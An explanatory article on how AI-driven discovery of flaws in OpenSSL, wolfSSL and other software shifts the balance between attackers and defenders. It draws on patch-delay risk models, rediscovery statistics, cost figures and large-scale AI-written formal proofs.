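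Delaying an update is sometimes reasonable. OpenSSL recommends installing fixes for High and Critical flaws as soon as possible, but scheduling those for Low and Moderate flaws "without undue haste". Most AI-found flaws in OpenSSL are rated Low or Moderate. An organisation that never decrypts CMS messages, for example, can wait until its next maintenance window to fix a crash in the CMS decryption code.

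No one seems to have published a count of how many systems have installed the 2026 fixes, and an accurate one would be hard to make. An internet scan for version numbers would count many backported fixes as missing, because backporting a fix often leaves the version number unchanged. It would also miss most programs that read CMS messages or PKCS#12 files, because those programs usually don't announce which library they use. For an accurate count, researchers would need data from distributors and device makers about which patched builds their customers run.

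## Does AI discovery favour attackers or defenders?

AI discovery probably favours people who install security updates within a few months and harms those who install them years later or never. Once a fix is installed, attackers can't use the flaw against that system. But they can study the published fix to find the flaw in software that hasn't been updated.

Researchers can test whether AI discovery favours attackers or defenders by measuring who finds a flaw first, how much it costs to find the flaw and turn it into an attack, and how long users stay vulnerable after its discovery.

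### A model of one flaw

Suppose that a defender finds a flaw today. Let r be the chance per year that some attacker finds it independently. Let D be the number of years until a particular user has installed the fix, and T the number of years the flaw would have lasted if the defender had missed it. The chance that an attacker learns of the flaw while this user is still vulnerable is:

Without the defender's find: 1 − (1 − r)^T

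With the defender's find: 1 − (1 − r)^D

The discovery reduces the risk by (1 − r)^D − (1 − r)^T, the chance that the first attacker would have found the flaw after the user patched but before the flaw would have disappeared anyway. The fix doesn't help if no attacker would ever have found the flaw, or if one finds it before the user patches.

Attackers can also learn from the fix. If q is the chance that one of them uses the fix to build an attack before this user installs it, the risk with the defender's find is 1 − (1 − r)^D × (1 − q).

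The table sets T at four years, close to the median lifetime of 4.18 years that Blessing and colleagues measured for older flaws. The prompt user patches after six months, with q at 5%, and the slow user patches after two years, with q at 30%. All the values other than T are illustrative.

| Chance per year that an attacker finds the flaw | Risk if no defender finds it | Prompt user's risk if a defender finds it | Slow user's risk if a defender finds it |
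|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 6% | 33% |
| 20% | 59% | 15% | 55% |
| 60% | 97% | 40% | 89% |

In the first row, the defender's discovery barely helps the prompt user and quadruples the slow user's risk, because attackers would probably never have noticed the flaw without the fix. In the second row, it cuts the prompt user's risk by 44 percentage points and the slow user's by only four. The benefit shrinks again if attackers have a 99% chance of finding the flaw each year, when even the prompt user's risk falls only from almost 100% to about 90%.

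AI can raise r as well as the number of flaws that defenders find. If r rises from 2% to 20%, the risk from a flaw that no defender finds rises from 8% to 59%, so defenders have much more reason to search. But even if they find every flaw, a user who patches promptly faces a 15% risk per flaw, about twice the risk before anyone had AI. Faster patching would reduce this to 3% if the total delay were one month and q were 1%.

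The model is crude because it counts knowledge of a flaw as dangerous even if an attacker never uses it, and because it holds r constant.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Nobody can measure r directly, because attackers don't publish what they find. The nearest substitute is how often different defenders find the same flaw. OpenSSL's advisories often credit several finders for one flaw, so shared credits give a rough measure of this.

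CVE-2026-28389, the missing-parameter flaw in CMS, is the extreme case, with eight finders from six separate parties: AISLE, Tencent, the security firm Praetorian, Seoul National University and two people with no listed employer. The table shows how many such cases there were among the 65 flaws that OpenSSL published in 2026 for version 3.5.

| Month in 2026 | Flaws published | Flaws with two or more separate finders |
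|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 1 |
| March | 1 | 0 |
| April | 6 | 2 |
| June | 15 | 5 |
| August | 10 | 4 |
| September | 13 | 5 |
| November | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 18 (28%) |

The count of 18 includes colleagues as one party and excludes two flaws whose finders may have worked together. Some of the other finders may also have collaborated without saying so, in which case 18 is slightly too high.

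Estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw were lower before AI. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's makers. They estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws per year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% were found by someone else within a year.

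OpenSSL's 28% also covers a shorter period, since a second finder normally has to report the flaw before the advisory comes out. If the advisory takes four months on average and the rate of rediscovery is constant, 28% equals about 62% over a year. Such quick rediscovery fits the available dates. In six cases with dates for both reports, the second came between nine days and nine weeks after the first, though longer gaps are harder to observe because the advisory may come out before a second report.

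The 62% rate reflects the combined effort of more than 60 people and teams who found OpenSSL flaws in 2026, so it is a poor estimate for a single attacker, who can do far less. The rate also varies greatly between flaws. Three similar flaws in CMS, where the code assumes an optional field is present, were each found separately by between four and six people or teams, but nobody else reported five of the seven logic errors that Alex Gaynor of Anthropic found. A missing check in CMS may therefore belong near the bottom of the first table, and an obscure error in Diffie–Hellman key exchange near the top. Fixing the simpler flaw may prevent more attacks, even if finding it was less impressive.

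A single determined searcher can still find many of the flaws that others find. The list credits Bhabani Sankar Das with ten flaws, seven of which others also found. An attacker who searched as hard as Das might have found many of the same ones.

AI may not be the main reason for the increase since 2017. Most credits don't mention the tools used, and more searchers would produce more duplicates even without AI. Different models may also find different flaws. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programming community's blog, describes a test in which three models produced very different lists. This was a single informal test, and any false alarms would make the lists overlap less than the real flaws do. But if the result is typical, attackers and defenders who use different models will find fewer of the same flaws.

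### What a flaw costs

The clearest public cost figure comes from the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a $1.2 million run that confirmed 948 flaws and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at about $1,280 per flaw and reports that the agents built a working exploit for each one. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws.

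An attack on a cryptographic library could cost much more. An attacker using the AI-found overflow in OpenSSL's CMS code to take over a well-protected system would probably need a second flaw, as well as a victim that decrypts messages from strangers. Forging a certificate that wolfSSL will accept requires no overflow exploit, but the attacker must be able to intercept the victim's traffic.

After discovery, defenders also have to sort through all the findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. An attacker can instead try the most promising findings and stop when one works.

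Defenders, however, can share their results. One company's search of OpenSSL helps everyone who installs the resulting fixes, while rival attackers who keep their discoveries secret each have to pay for their own search.

Cheaper searches for vulnerabilities help both attackers and defenders. AISLE repeats a claim that open models can match expensive ones at as little as 1/600 of the computing cost, and presents this as good news for defenders. The evidence for the claim is disputed. If the claim is right, attackers will benefit too, because they can run the same open models without a company monitoring their requests.

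### The case for defenders

Defenders have had early access to some of the strongest models. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and OpenAI had not released the model it used to search Linux when it published the results.

The value of a head start for defenders depends on how quickly users patch. Suppose r stays at 2% for six months, then jumps to 20% when attackers get a similar model. The head start lowers the risk from 15% to 6% for the prompt user, who has patched by then, but only from 55% to 50% for the slow user. OpenSSL can fix most reported flaws within six months, but some routers go years without new firmware.

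Defenders' lead may also be short, since open models tend to follow the best private ones within months. AISLE says Fort quickly built a system that found real flaws in FreeBSD and OpenBSD after Mythos had scanned them. Fort's system is free and open source, so attackers can use it too.

Another argument for defenders is that a library contains a finite number of old flaws, and each fix permanently removes one from every updated copy. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled attackers and defenders both investing more in finding software flaws. They concluded that the increase favours attackers at first but defenders once investment is high enough.

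Suppose a library has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally likely to find any one of them. Defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. Attackers succeed if they find at least one that the defenders missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Attackers rarely find anything when both sides search badly, and when both search very well, defenders have already fixed almost everything that attackers find. The dangerous period is between these extremes, and even a 90% success rate is not enough to end it.

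It is hard to tell where OpenSSL is on this curve. The share of old flaws in its advisories has fallen, but two of the eight flaws it disclosed in November were already in version 1.0.2, released in 2015.

New code also adds to the stock of flaws. All eight November flaws affected OpenSSL 4.1.0, a version so new that the September advisories don't mention it. A security update, version 3.0.16, fixed the binary-field flaw CVE-2024-9143 in February 2025 but also introduced an out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL's HTTP client. AISLE found that flaw, and OpenSSL published it less than eight months after the update. That is a long time for users to run faulty code, but far shorter than the four-year median for older flaws.

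Maintainers could do better by searching new code before they release it. If they remove a flaw then, no user has to install a patch, and attackers can't use the fix against anyone running an earlier release. AI may give defenders their clearest advantage here. The flaws in 4.1.0 show that these searches don't yet catch everything, although some finders may have reported them before the release and then waited for a fix.

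AI-written patches could shorten the delay for flaws that do reach users, but 1Password's experiment suggests that they are still unreliable for difficult flaws.

### Cheaper proofs

Proofs could give defenders an advantage that attackers can't copy. A proof that code has no memory errors rules out every attack that relies on one, within the limits of what the proof covers. Attackers gain little from writing their own proofs, except perhaps to avoid wasting time on sound code.

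Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, and the proofs ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

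The project started from existing fuzz targets and automatically turned each one into a precise statement to prove:

For every input below 64 MB, this program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

Claude then wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 targets. They apply to compiled code for RISC-V processors and assume a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

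Claude had to repair the code before some of the proofs could succeed. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. In separate work, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard. Neither libexpat nor zlib is a cryptographic library, so the project is good evidence that such proofs have become practical, but not that they exist for OpenSSL or wolfSSL.

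The same method would suit OpenSSL's message and certificate parsers, where AI has found many memory errors. But the proof would cover only the code the target reaches and inputs below the size limit, so it would miss CVE-2026-34180, an ASN.1 flaw that needs an input of more than two gigabytes. The proof also wouldn't detect a forged signature unless the target contained an assertion about signatures.

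That last limit is partly fixable. OpenSSL's large-number target already asserts that two ways of calculating a^b mod c agree, and a proof of that assertion would cover every number up to the size limit. It could therefore find the rare carry errors that agents and fuzzers both struggle with. The proof would probably be much harder to write than one about memory errors.

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make verification common by making proofs far cheaper. He argued in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's mistakes matter little here, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The argument is strong for proofs, but it doesn't apply to the specification, which a checker can't validate.

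Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further and argues that security may no longer depend on racing to patch. Galois sells formal verification, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Verified code also has to reach users. A verified version of OpenSSL would not protect a router that still runs a version from 2018, and any fixes made during the proof would show attackers what was wrong with the old version.

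### The case for attackers

An attacker needs one usable flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, made this argument in response to AISLE's January discoveries. He wrote that attackers can search a narrow area in depth, while defenders often have fewer resources and must spread them across the whole program.

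However, most flaws in cryptographic libraries would be of little use to an attacker. OpenSSL rated 53 of its 65 flaws for 2026 as Low severity. An attacker who wants a particular company's private keys may have to find many flaws before one works against that company. The argument is stronger for attackers who don't care whom they attack, because they can look for victims vulnerable to the flaw they have.

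Patches also reveal flaws, because an attacker can compare the old and new code, and a model can do much of that reading. AISLE's website describes research on using models to identify "negative-day" vulnerabilities in public code changes, before the flaws have CVEs. AISLE did this for defence, but the method would work equally well for an attacker.

Maintainers can respond by keeping fixes private until a release is ready, as OpenSSL now usually does, but this gives others more time to find the flaw independently. If r is 60% a year, each extra month of secrecy carries about a 7% chance that an attacker finds the flaw. If r is 2% a year, the chance is less than 0.2%. Secrecy is therefore better for obscure flaws than for simple ones that several people have already reported.

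Calif reported two critical flaws in the PHP programming language to its maintainers on 11 August 2026, and OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). A human-led audit had raised one of the flaws in 2024, but the maintainers could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation said that a security company published software containing the fix before the official release on 21 October, so attackers could study it while other users waited.

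*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but the margin could have been small. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted exploit on 17 October but couldn't tell whether it would have worked. The attempt came 67 days after Calif's report, and the fix took 71 days, so even a two-month lead can be too short to complete a repair.

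Greig cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch. PHP servers are easy to reach from the internet, unlike much of the faulty code in OpenSSL, so this case shows what could happen after an unusually serious cryptographic flaw rather than a typical one.

### Has anyone attacked the AI-found flaws?

The public records of OpenSSL's most serious AI-found flaws contain no confirmed attacks. OpenSSL's 2026 list mentions no attacks using any of its 65 flaws, whether or not AI found them. CISA knew of no attacks using the PKCS#7 flaw that Claude found, though it checked only a day after the advisory.

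The closest thing to an attack involves CVE-2025-15467, the overflow in OpenSSL's CMS code. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE as writing that people had quickly developed exploits for it online. An exploit shows that an attack may be possible, but researchers often write exploits to test systems, and AISLE's statement doesn't mention any use against a victim.

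The lack of recorded attacks is somewhat reassuring, but it is far from proof that none happened. OpenSSL writes its entries when it publishes a flaw and may not update them to record later attacks. Victims may also not recognise an attack. A company whose email gateway crashes might just restart it, and if a wolfSSL client accepted a forged certificate, the connection would look normal. Attackers who found a flaw before it was published would also have good reason to use it sparingly.

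Schneier expects both attackers and defenders to use AI to find flaws. Anthropic's researchers, who have used AI for defence, wrote in October that the standard defences against cyberattacks "are no longer sufficient". For cryptographic libraries, most public evidence so far is of defenders finding flaws before any known attack. Knowing how many of those flaws attackers had already found would be much more informative. The best evidence would be old attack tools that exploit one of the flaws, or old network recordings that show such an attack.
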